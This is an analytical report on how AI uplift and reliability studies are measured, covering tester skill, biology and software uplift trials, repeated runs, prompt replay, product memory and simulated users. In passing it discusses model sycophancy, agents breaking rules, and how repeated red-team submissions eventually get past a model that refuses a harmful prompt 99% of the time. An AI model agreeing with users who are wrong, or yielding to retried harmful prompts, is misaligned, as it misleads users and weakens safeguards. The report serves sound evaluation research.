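Accuracy seems to have improved for the psychiatric article and worsened for the gun violence article, though neither change was statistically significant. Bashardoust and colleagues suggest that the effect of training depended on the article's complexity. A simpler explanation is that the group that started with the gun violence article wrote more accurate posts in general, since it scored about a point higher on both articles. Averaging the two changes removes this difference between the groups and leaves an improvement of 0.16 points, with a margin of error of roughly 0.8.

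The course may therefore have done nothing, or it may have prevented almost one error per post. Even a clear improvement would have been hard to attribute to the course, because every journalist took it and practice alone could have made the second post better. Still, the result shows that testers can feel more expert without producing measurably better work, so self-rated skill is a poor way to sort them into novices and experts.

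Koyuturk and colleagues also trained their 60 participants, who each did two ranking tasks before the training and two after. Everyone watched a video about AI that covered sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user who is wrong. A second video gave 28 people general advice on clear prompting. The other 32 learned ways to counter sycophancy, such as leaving their own assumptions out of a prompt and asking for criticism and evidence.

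Neither kind of training measurably improved people's final rankings after adjustment for their initial ones. The anti-sycophancy training made no clear difference to how many of a person's wrong items reappeared in the model's advice. It did make the model less likely to put a wrong item in the same position as the user had, with the odds falling by about three quarters relative to the change in the other group (95% confidence interval 27% to 91%).

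That effect may be partly due to chance. Before the training, on a related measure, the model's rankings agreed more closely with the users' rankings in the anti-sycophancy group, so some of the fall could be a return to a typical level. Koyuturk and colleagues conclude that the training improved the model's advice but report no test of whether the advice became more accurate.

Training makes testers more equal only if it helps weaker testers more than stronger ones. If two testers succeed 20% and 40% of the time and training adds 15 points to each, both improve but the gap is still 20 points. In the study of journalists, there was no sign that their skills became more equal. The confidence interval for average accuracy was wider after the course in both groups, which suggests that scores varied at least as much as before. This evidence is weak because the groups were small and the article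 had changed.

Training people until they pass a practical test should equalise their skill better than training everyone for the same two hours. The lessons also need to suit every model in the comparison, because a course built around one model's features could give that model an advantage.

### Whom developers recruited in 2026

Panels can differ a lot, even between models from one company. The table summarises the human tests of biological and chemical risk in four of Anthropic's system cards from 2026.

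| Model | Testers | Subject knowledge | Skill with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | More than a dozen red-teamers | Specialists | Not described |
| | 12 people with the model in one trial, 10 in another | PhD-level biologists without weapons expertise | Not described |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | 5 teams of three | A PhD biologist and an operations expert in each | An experienced AI user in each |
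| | 7 people with the model, 3 with only the internet | PhD chemists | Not described |
| | 6 pairs | 3 plant disease specialists, 3 general microbiologists | An AI expert in each pair |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | None | | |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | A red-teaming panel, including 3 chemists | Specialists | Not described |
| | Company fellows | Science and technology backgrounds | Not described |
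| | 5 pairs | 2 plant disease specialists, 3 general microbiologists | An AI expert in each pair |

For Mythos 5, Anthropic used "non-expert" to mean people with PhDs in chemistry who were not weapons specialists. But its lower risk threshold concerns help for people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. If PhD holders fail with a model's help, less qualified people would probably fail too. However, the amount of uplift could be very different between the two groups, because PhD holders can do more without the model and may also get more out of it.

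The April tests appear to show a large difference between experts and non-experts. Most of the specialists using Mythos Preview produced a plan that they judged to have only narrow gaps. None of the ten biologists in a similar trial produced a plan that graders considered both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. However, the specialists rated their own plans, while outside experts graded the biologists' plans. Part of the difference may come from stricter grading, so Anthropic would need the same people to grade both sets of plans to measure the difference between the groups.

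Anthropic and the Frontier Design Group separated the two kinds of expertise more clearly in their paired exercise for Mythos 5. Every biologist worked with an AI expert, so the teams differed mainly in subject knowledge. Each team had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the three general teams outscored all three specialist teams, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

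Six teams are too few to support that conclusion. If both kinds of team were equally good, general teams would still take the top two places 20% of the time. In September, on the same task with Mythos 5.1, the specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart. Anthropic then concluded that specialists kept a modest edge. The two exercises suggest that the gap is small when an AI expert is present. Neither included teams working without the model, so they don't establish how much of the gap the model closed.

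Pairing subject experts with AI experts is an alternative to training, which Anthropic does not mention in its descriptions of these trials. Pairing probably brings a team closer to the best obtainable performance than a short course would. But the team's performance does not represent that of a biologist working alone, and it may depend heavily on which AI expert joins.

The fellows who tested Mythos 5.1 are harder to classify. Anthropic gave them instructions similar to the specialists', and the fellows' plans were only marginally feasible. They found they needed their own subject knowledge to ask useful questions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that AI company employees may have more technical skill than many of the attackers they represent, and the same could be true of fellows. Without a measure of the fellows' skill with AI, readers can't assign their result to either novice column or compare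 it fairly with that of another company's non-experts.

All these comparisons are fragile because they involve few testers. An outside review, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, objects that the human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemistry. Two of those chemists gave the model 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. The median is 3, but it would have been 0 if one of the two had also given it 0.

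For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI drew on red-teaming, outside testing, earlier laboratory studies with people, and four automated tests related to the High level. In one test, the model answered 56% of virology troubleshooting questions correctly. The threshold, based on human experts' performance, was 31%. The test measures how accurately the model answers, but not whether a novice in a laboratory could ask it the right question or recognise a wrong answer.

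## How does users' learning affect studies of whether AI makes people more capable?

The measured benefit of AI can grow, shrink or change sign as people learn. Both groups in an uplift study learn the subject, usually with the same amount of practice time, but only the group with AI also learns how to use it. A short trial can therefore understate how much AI would help people who are skilled at using it. The main trials so far don't show how large this effect is, because none measured skill with AI separately from everything else that changed.

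### Two learning curves

Let A(t) be the average score of people who have practised for t hours with AI, and N(t) the average score of people who have practised for t hours without it. Uplift at time t is the gap between the two:

U(t) = A(t) − N(t)

The gap widens only while the people with AI are improving faster. The invented scores below show one way this could happen.

| Hours of practice | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
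|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 22% | 2 points |
| 10 | 30% | 38% | 8 points |
| 40 | 40% | 58% | 18 points |
| 100 | 45% | 70% | 25 points |

A ten-hour trial would find an 8-point uplift, about a third of the 25 points that people gain after 100 hours. If a new tool slows people down at first, the uplift could start below zero and become positive later.

A short trial can also overstate the benefit of AI. Suppose that over 100 hours, people's success rate on a task rises from 20% to 85% without AI and from 50% to 90% with it. The uplift falls from 30 points to 5, because AI mainly helps people reach a similar level sooner.

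The choice of measure also matters, because the same data can show uplift rising or falling as users learn. Suppose success rises from 2% to 20% without AI and from 10% to 40% with it. The difference between the two rates grows from 8 percentage points to 20, but their ratio falls from 5 to 2.

A single uplift figure also combines skill with the AI and skill at the task itself. If the groups start out equal and the two kinds of skill simply add up, then

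U(t) = H(t) + [S_A(t) − S_N(t)]

Here H(t) is the help people get from the AI after t hours of using it, and S_A(t) and S_N(t) are the gains in unaided skill in the groups with and without AI. If the model stays the same, any lasting growth in H(t) is evaluator learning, with the study's participants as the evaluators.

Uplift can stay flat while H(t) and unaided skill both change. Suppose H(t) rises from 10 points to 20, but relying on AI leaves people 10 points behind in unaided skill. Uplift is then 10 points at both the start and the end. The experiments in which people did worse after losing access to AI are a good reason to take this possibility seriously.

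Researchers could separate the two parts by testing both groups with and without AI at the end. In this example, people who had practised without AI might score 50% unaided and 60% with AI, while those who had practised with it might score 40% and 60%. AI adds 10 points for the first group and 20 for the second, so practice with the tool accounts for 10 points of the second group's gain. An ordinary trial would compare only the second group's 60% with AI and the first group's 50% without it. None of the trials below included all four tests.

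### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by the research group Active Site that gave participants plenty of time to practise. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone in a biology laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

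The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, along with the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before being assigned to a group, so both groups began with the same training, but only the group with AI access could build on it during the sessions.

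The main outcome was whether participants completed three tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to keep cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The table shows the difference in success rates for each task.

| Task | With AI minus without | 95% confidence interval |
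|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | +4.2 points | −8.6 to +16.9 |
| Growing cells | +13.6 points | −1.8 to +28.1 |
| Assembling DNA | −2.8 points | −14.9 to +9.2 |
| Producing a virus | +6.3 points | −5.2 to +17.8 |
| Measuring RNA | +3.8 points | −5.6 to +13.4 |
| All three core tasks | −1.4 points | −9.9 to +6.9 |

The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. The tasks were much harder than expected, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers later calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. When they combined all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked.

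Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 850 each over the 37 sessions that a typical participant attended, so the study did not test first-use performance. But participants could attempt a task as often as they liked, and a single success counted as completing it. The share who had succeeded could therefore rise but not fall over the eight weeks, even if nobody got better at using AI.

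The timing of the successes is weak evidence that poor prompting was not the main obstacle. If it had been, we might expect the benefit of AI to grow with practice. On the first task, measuring liquids, people with AI succeeded after a median of about two days, compared with three days for the others, and needed fewer attempts, so AI was already useful at the start. On the DNA task, which people worked on for much longer, AI gave no clear advantage. But the tasks were too different for a firm conclusion. The DNA task required the models to analyse genetic sequences, and they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

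Heavier use of AI did not predict success either, although the researchers tested this only for growing cells. An increase of one standard deviation in use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, so heavier use could have helped a lot or not at all. Struggling participants may also have asked the models more questions, which would hide a benefit. Participants who reported more experience with AI before the trial did not clearly do better with it (odds ratio 0.78, interval 0.46 to 1.31).

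Hong and colleagues suggest that effective use may require more prompting skill than participants had or gained from the course. About 40% of those with AI never uploaded a photograph for analysis to the OpenAI or Google models, the only ones for which the researchers had records. People who uploaded more images did no better at growing cells, although photographs would seem useful in a laboratory. The amount of use is also a poor measure of skill, since a heavy user may be sending the same vague question repeatedly. The trial doesn't show whether better prompting would have helped.

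Between weeks 2 and 8, people with AI also became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Hong and colleagues attribute this decline in confidence to the models' limitations, because both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration. Part of the decline may also reflect learning, as users found out where the models made mistakes. Or it may reflect a change in the work, since participants faced a different mix of tasks by week 8. None of these explanations means that people had become worse at using AI.

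The models also changed during the trial, which ended on August 22. Everyone in the AI group gained access to GPT-5 on August 7 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, so the comparison between the groups is still fair. But better models could explain any late improvement in the AI group. To measure learning, the researchers would have needed to give participants similar tasks early and late in the trial, with the same model both times.

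### A first and second attempt at Los Alamos

A much smaller study has results at two points on the curves. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done this kind of laboratory work. They had three days to make bacteria produce a particular protein. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used the internet alone. Anyone who failed could try again, and the researchers later checked the finished samples for the protein.

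| | First attempt, without AI | First attempt, with AI | After two attempts, without AI | After two attempts, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Produced the protein | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The uplift halved from 40 points to 20 when measured by who finished, as if the people without AI were catching up, but it stayed at 20 points when measured by who produced the protein. The difference comes from just two people, one in each group, whose samples failed the check.

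Ten people are too few to show how the gap changed. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so better results on the second attempt may reflect the experts' advice more than practice. The researchers call the study a pilot and argue that future work should focus on how people use AI rather than on statistical significance. Some participants found that reading o1's long answers slowed them down, and more practised users might have asked for shorter ones.

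### Alternating between AI and no AI

A study led by Scale AI and SecureBio, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a far larger benefit on computer-based biology tasks. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, a factor of about three and a half. The paper describes this as being 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is the ratio of the odds of a correct answer (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

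The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a test of molecular biology techniques, models alone scored 49% and people with AI scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, the scores were 61% and 42%. Participants could apparently have gained a lot by giving the model the question and copying its answer. These gaps suggest how much uplift might still grow as people learn to use AI. The missing skill here may be knowing when to trust it. The researchers found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

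However, copying is not always the best strategy. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, people with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. Participants may also have had little chance to learn which strategy worked. The researchers did not have the answers to most of the questions, so they could not have told participants which of their answers to those questions were right.

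The study combined two designs. Ten people without science degrees alternated between working with AI and without it on successive tasks over two months. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds worked either with AI or without it, but not both, and typically did a single coding task.

Alternating between tasks with and without AI largely removes the effect of steady improvement. If someone does the odd-numbered tasks without AI and the even-numbered ones with it, the AI tasks come only one place later on average. Even if accuracy rises by half a percentage point per task, the measured uplift grows by only half a point. Steady improvement therefore can't explain a jump from 5% to 17%.

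Carryover is a bigger concern. It could make the uplift look too small if using AI helps people's later unaided work, or too large if it harms that work. Because the order was fixed, participants could also predict their next condition and might have saved their effort for the tasks with AI.

The paper reports no analysis of order, period effects or carryover. The rise over time in scores with AI, mentioned earlier, occurred within single tasks, where participants submitted a best guess every 30 minutes. The paper does not compare the gap between conditions in the first month with the gap in the second, which would come closest to showing whether uplift grew with practice. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, which could also have affected the gap, but the researchers say that only 11% of participants used it and that it had no significant effect on the results.

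The overall figure also mixes people at different stages of practice. The ten alternating participants produced all the results on six of the eight tests, and by the end they had spent two months working with AI on and off. Most of the other 47 participants did one task. Comparing the two groups can't isolate the effect of practice, because they also differed in background and took different tests. The word "novice" is also misleading here because it refers only to biology. Some participants already had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them, so they had probably learned much of what they could have learned from practice.

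Uplift can disappear without any change in people's skill with AI. In a long virology task, participants without AI scored 58% and those with it scored 53%, which is not a clear difference. Unlike in the other tests, the researchers had given everyone the key research paper. They suggest that this changed the task from finding information to interpreting it, which removed much of AI's advantage. In terms of the two curves, providing the paper raised N(t) and closed the gap.

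### METR's first experiment with software developers

Experienced professionals are a useful contrast because they have much less left to learn about the subject. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied such professionals in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

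Each developer kept switching between working with and without AI, so they had about the same experience of the project in both conditions. Growing familiarity with the code therefore can't explain the slowdown. But the 19% is an average over the whole experiment, and AI may have slowed developers more at the beginning than at the end.

A common objection is that the developers hadn't learned to use the tools well. METR described them as having moderate experience with AI, and the programmer Simon Willison noted in a blog post about the study that their exposure to language models varied. Neither description is enough to tell whether inexperience explains the slowdown. The 19% average could mean that everyone was about 19% slower, or that 12 developers took 30% longer and four practised ones saved 14%.

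Comparing experienced and inexperienced users within the group would not settle it either. Developers who find AI useful are likely to use it more, so the experienced ones may have been better suited to it from the start. Checking whether each developer's slowdown shrank from early tasks to late ones would be more informative, but 246 tasks are too few for a precise answer. By a rough calculation from the published interval, even a fall from 37% slower in the first half to 4% slower in the second would not be statistically significant.

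The 19% figure is still a valid estimate for developers like these, with the experience they had and the tools of early 2025. The objection is stronger when people use the figure to predict how much AI will help developers who have worked with it for a year, because the experiment did not measure how developers perform once they are practised with AI.

### Why the later results cannot be credited to learning

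METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned, and 47 new ones joined. METR (2026) reports that tasks now appeared to take less time with AI, though both new intervals include zero.

| Developers | Estimated change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
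| 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers may have learned to use AI. The change from +19% to −18% is probably too large to be luck alone. If the two estimates were independent, chance would produce a difference that large only about 2% of the time. The gap between returning and new developers is much weaker evidence, because chance would produce one at least as large about a third of the time.

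But other things changed besides practice. By late 2025, many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task by themselves. The developers also chose different tasks, and six of the original 16 did not take part. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, some smaller and less mature. Developers with little practice using a better tool could have shown the same improvement as developers with more practice using the old one. To separate the two effects, METR would have needed some developers to use the early-2025 tools again.

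METR considers its new data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

Developers' choices after random assignment also affected the results. Some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the slowest of these tasks, unaided work would look faster than it was. Others ran several agents at once or did unrelated work while waiting for one, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken. Some said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, which a measure of time does not capture.

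METR thinks these problems probably make its estimates too pessimistic about AI. They can also hide the effect of learning. Suppose AI at first cuts the time needed by 30% on three tasks in ten and by 5% on the rest, for an average saving of 12.5%. With practice, the saving on the first group grows to 50%, which raises the true average to 18.5%. But developers now hold back two thirds of the first group because they don't want to do those tasks without AI. The average saving among the tasks they still submit is only 10.6%, so the measured benefit falls even though developers have become better at using AI.

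Practice with AI may also change how people work without it. One developer compared unaided work to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If people become slower or less patient without AI, the gap between their performance with and without it widens, even if they have stopped getting better at using it. An experiment that compares the same developers with and without AI would count the wider gap as a larger benefit from AI.

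METR is considering several new designs that would suit different questions about learning. Short, intensive experiments with higher pay should persuade more people to follow the rules, but they leave less time for practice. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI would let one group practise continuously. METR expects this design to make a representative group harder to recruit and to require more people for the same precision. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back tasks where AI helps most, but the assigned tasks might be less like their normal work.

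### What practitioners say about changing skill

In July and August 2025, Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies. Their paper, *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), describes users' changing skill with AI as a recurring difficulty. The studies the interviewees had worked on had a median of 110 participants. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the paper contains little about how developers handle the problem internally.

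One practitioner said that "comparison over time is very difficult" even with the same participants, because six months later they are more familiar with language models and will perform differently. Another pointed out that researchers can't simply rerun an uplift study on a newer model, as they can with a benchmark, because they would have to recruit new people, who would probably have more experience with AI than the first group. The difference between the two studies would then reflect both the new model and its users' greater experience.

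The group without AI can also become a poor comparison as AI spreads into ordinary tools. Researchers may instead compare a new model with whatever people already use, but one practitioner warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which many small changes hide a large one. If each of six new models raises success by 5 points over the previous one, six studies could each report a modest uplift while success rises by 30 points overall. Some of that rise would come from practice, but the studies would not show how much.

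Paskov and colleagues distinguish two ways in which participants' skill with AI can make a study's results misleading. If participants are less skilled than the people a decision concerns, the result may be correct for the participants but wrong for those people. If one group in the study happens to include more skilled users than the other, the comparison between the groups may be wrong even for the participants.

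The practitioners suggested measuring skill during recruitment, balancing it between the groups, offering introductory training or adjusting for it in the analysis. These steps mainly deal with differences at the start. They don't stop people with AI from improving during the study, and researchers who want to estimate practised performance should not try to stop them. Measuring skill again at the end would show how much it had grown. But adjusting the main result for that later score would be a mistake, because it would remove part of the benefit that access to AI produced.

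## How can the model be measured with the tester's input held fixed?

The most direct way to measure model reliability is to submit the same prompt many times to the same version of a model, with the same settings, and count how often the result is acceptable. Because the prompt never changes, evaluator learning can't affect the count. This works well for single prompts but is much harder to apply to conversations, because what a person types next depends on the model's last reply. Simulated users can keep a conversation going, but they often behave differently from real people.

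### One prompt, many runs

Suppose a model succeeds on 70% of independent runs of a prompt. In three runs, the chances are:

- All three succeed: 0.7³ = 34.3%
- At least one succeeds: 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3%

Researchers write "pass@k" for success on at least one of k runs and "pass^k" for success on all of them. A tester who can recognise a good answer and is willing to try three times will almost always get one. But a company that needs three unattended refunds to go right will have at least one go wrong about two times in three.

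A model can seem to improve when the tester has only learned to retry. If a tester accepts the first answer on Monday but makes up to three attempts on Friday, the success rate rises from 70% to 97.3% with the same prompts and the same model. In red-teaming, a model that refuses a harmful prompt 99% of the time has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 300 submissions.

An average alone doesn't show how much retrying helps. The table compares two models that both succeed on 70% of runs.

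| | One run | All of three runs | At least one of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 70% of the time on every task | 70% | 34.3% | 97.3% |
| Always succeeds on 7 tasks in 10, never on the rest | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Only repeated runs of each task can distinguish these models, and a few runs can't precisely measure the success rate on one prompt. A model with a true success rate of 37% would pass three runs out of three about 5% of the time. Seven successes in ten runs give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 89%, and 70 in 100 give 60% to 78%.

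### Current results for AI agents

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) applied repeated runs to AI agents that use tools such as web browsers and databases. They tested 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted tasks from two benchmarks, five times each. GAIA has 165 tasks that require research and reasoning, and τ-bench simulates customer service. The researchers used only the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that an earlier audit had found to be error-free.

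They calculated twelve measures in four groups.

| Group | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether results, actions and costs stay the same when an agent repeats a task |
| Robustness | How much accuracy falls after rewording, tool faults or changes in data format |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks rules, and how serious the breaches are |

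A task's consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its runs that succeed. The score is 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives agents average scores from 0.55 to 0.87. If these are simple averages over tasks, the most consistent agent had mixed results on 14% to 20% of tasks, and the least consistent on 47% to 70%. These scores replace lower ones in a preprint, whose faulty formula gave every task with mixed results a zero.

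An agent can be consistent and still perform badly. The least accurate agent succeeded 16.7% of the time but scored 0.80 for consistency, because it usually failed the same tasks. Another succeeded 50.3% of the time and scored 0.55. The share of tasks on which every run succeeds is closer to model reliability, because reliability requires acceptable results. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a strict version of this measure, in which a run counts as a success only if it also leaves stored data correct and has no unwanted side effects. A run that issued the right refund but also cancelled another order would fail.

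The result most relevant to testers is that rewording a task's instructions without changing the request could reduce an agent's accuracy by about a quarter. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task's instructions. Accuracy on the paraphrases was between 76% and 96% of accuracy on the original wording, depending on the agent.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Their overall reliability scores range from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. But the two scales are hard to compare, because an agent that always fails can get a perfect score for consistency. Most agents are also already near the maximum for robustness, which leaves the overall score little room to rise. The six most accurate agents also have the six highest reliability scores. The finding that agents still give mixed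 results on many tasks is better supported than the comparison of improvement rates.

### Replaying a tester's prompts

Researchers can use replay to find out whether a tester's score rose because of the prompts or the model. The procedure has four steps:

1. During the test, log every prompt and attached file, along with the model's exact version and settings.
2. Choose early and late prompts that deal with similar tasks.
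3. Submit all of them to the same version of the model on the same day, several times each and always in a new session.
4. Shuffle the answers and give them to scorers who don't know which came from early prompts.

The tester's success rate rose from 40% in the first hour to 60% in the third. The table shows what the results would suggest if both hours' prompts were replayed on the third-hour version of the model.

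| Early prompts, replayed | Late prompts, replayed | Likely reason for the original rise |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | The tester wrote better prompts |
| 60% | 60% | The model improved |
| 50% | 60% | Both, in equal parts |
| 40% | 40% | Something replay leaves out, such as retries, earlier messages, product memory or lenient scoring |

Adding prompts usually reduces the standard error more than running each prompt more times. Suppose the average success rate is 50%, but rates for individual prompts vary with a standard deviation of 30 points. Running 20 prompts ten times each gives a standard error of about 7.3 points. Running the same 20 prompts 100 times each lowers it only to 6.8 points, while running 200 different prompts once each lowers it to 3.5.

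Replay can also underrate a new model because testers can't adapt their prompts to it. In Jahani and colleagues' picture-copying task, such adaptation accounted for about half of the newer generator's advantage.

### What a logged-in account can change

A clean session helps isolate the effect of a prompt, but many people use chatbots through accounts that store information about them. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, argue that the same prompt can get a different answer from a logged-in account. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts and copy the answers back. They also sent the prompts to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through a programming interface that kept no memory.

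Answers from personal accounts varied much more than those from clean sessions. When the prompt asked for company recommendations, Tesla appeared in 93% of answers from clean sessions and 35% of those from personal accounts. For Patagonia, the figures were 91% and 37%. On one multiple-choice medical question, the answers from personal accounts included all four options.

Memory may not explain the whole difference, because a chat app can also add hidden instructions or use different settings. The researchers chose benchmark questions whose answers already varied in clean sessions, so the results don't show how often memory would change the answer to a typical question.

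A second experiment used only the programming interface, which avoided the differences between it and the app, and added invented user profiles or other people's chat histories to the prompts. With chat histories added, GPT-4o mini answered 23% of 514 benchmark questions in at least one way that it had not in ten clean runs, which had no added context. That figure probably overstates the effect, since another ten clean runs would also have produced some new answers. But scores varied across ten simulated users by about as much as the 3.7-point gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard.

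Product memory is therefore a confounder, because researchers can mistake its effect for evaluator learning or a better model. They can estimate the effect by submitting the late prompts both from the tester's account, set not to save anything new, and from a clean session. Whether to remove the effect depends on the purpose of the test. An employer whose staff will keep memory on should include it.

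### Why replay breaks down in conversations

Suppose a model offers three designs and the tester replies, "Use the second one, but make it cheaper." If a new model offers only one design, or asks a question first, the recorded reply makes no sense. Replaying all the tester's messages would then penalise the new model for mishandling replies written in response to another model's output.

Researchers can hold the tester's input fixed by replaying one turn at a time. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, keep the earlier part of a real conversation fixed and generate only the next reply with a new model. OpenAI uses this method to estimate how often a model will misbehave after release and then checks the estimate against real use, as described in its *Deployment Simulation*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want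 to predict how often AI models will fail*, the method correctly predicted the direction of error trends 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models.

In another test, OpenAI used five of its models to generate new final replies to about 100,000 public WildChat conversations. It then compared the rates of 19 kinds of bad behaviour in those replies with estimates from production. Outside researchers can use public logs, but OpenAI warns that older ones may not reveal the same failures, or the same failure rates, as current private conversations.

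Replaying a single turn cannot measure how well a whole conversation goes. If each reply has an independent 95% chance of being acceptable, a ten-reply conversation has only a 60% chance of containing no bad replies. The fixed conversation history also contains the old model's replies. If that model misunderstood the request, the user may have spent several messages correcting a mistake the new model would not have made.

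### The model alone, the person alone and both together

ChatBench is useful for testing how well fixed prompts predict results with people, because it includes scores for the model alone, the user alone and the two together on the same questions. Chang and colleagues tested the models alone in two ways, collecting 50 answers per question with each. One method required the model to answer with a single letter, as many benchmarks do, and the other gave it the full question and let it answer freely.

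Averaged over five subjects and two models, the single-letter scores differed from the scores of people using the chatbot by 21 percentage points, and the free-answer scores differed by 10. Copying the format of ordinary use therefore removed about half of the difference, without requiring any users.

Fixed prompts were much worse at predicting which questions people would get right. Across questions, the free-answer score correlated at about 0.45 with the score of people using AI. If people had simply received the model's usual answers, the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94, even allowing for the small number of users per question.

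Only 34% of conversations went as a benchmark assumes, with the person submitting nearly the exact question and accepting the answer. The effect of involving people also depended on the model. With GPT-4o, people using the chatbot scored lower than the model alone on 57% of questions and higher on 15%. With the weaker Llama model, they scored lower on 39% and higher on 44%. The biology study led by Scale AI and SecureBio also found that models alone often outscored the novices using them.

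Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which people got a question wrong even though GPT-4o always answered it correctly on its own. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations. In the rest, it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often after an incomplete prompt. People's prompts seem to have caused more of these errors than people refusing to believe a correct answer.

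The comparison with people working alone is more favourable to AI. Among participants who answered each question before using the chatbot, 54% of wrong answers became right and 10% of right answers became wrong. At those rates, a group that scored 50% alone would score 72% with AI. A test of the model alone could not have shown this gain, because it doesn't measure what people already know.

### Simulated users as testers that do not learn

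A simulated user is usually a language model told to play a person. Unlike a recorded prompt, it can respond to whatever the tested model says. It can also start every conversation with no memory of the last one, so a team could in principle use the same tester on this year's model and next year's.

However, simulated users often make a model look better than it is. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with 451 people and kept the same agent and 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Simulated customers gave more information at once and complained less than people did. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*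 (2026) adds that τ-bench's simulated customer cannot give up on its goal, whereas a real customer might.

This also affects Rabanser and colleagues' results, because one of their two benchmarks was τ-bench. When an agent succeeds on one run and fails on the next, part of the reason may be that the simulated customer wrote something different.

A simulated user doesn't learn, but replacing it with a newer one can change the score just as a human tester's learning would. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested one agent on 115 tasks with several simulated customers. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A team that upgraded its simulator between two tests could mistake such a difference for an improvement in the agent.

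Seshadri and colleagues also ran 18 of the tasks with human participants. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five. Part of the gap on the hardest tasks arises because they were selected for those five failures, and an agent with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. The mismatch between simulated and human results was larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English, so the same simulator can represent some groups worse than others.

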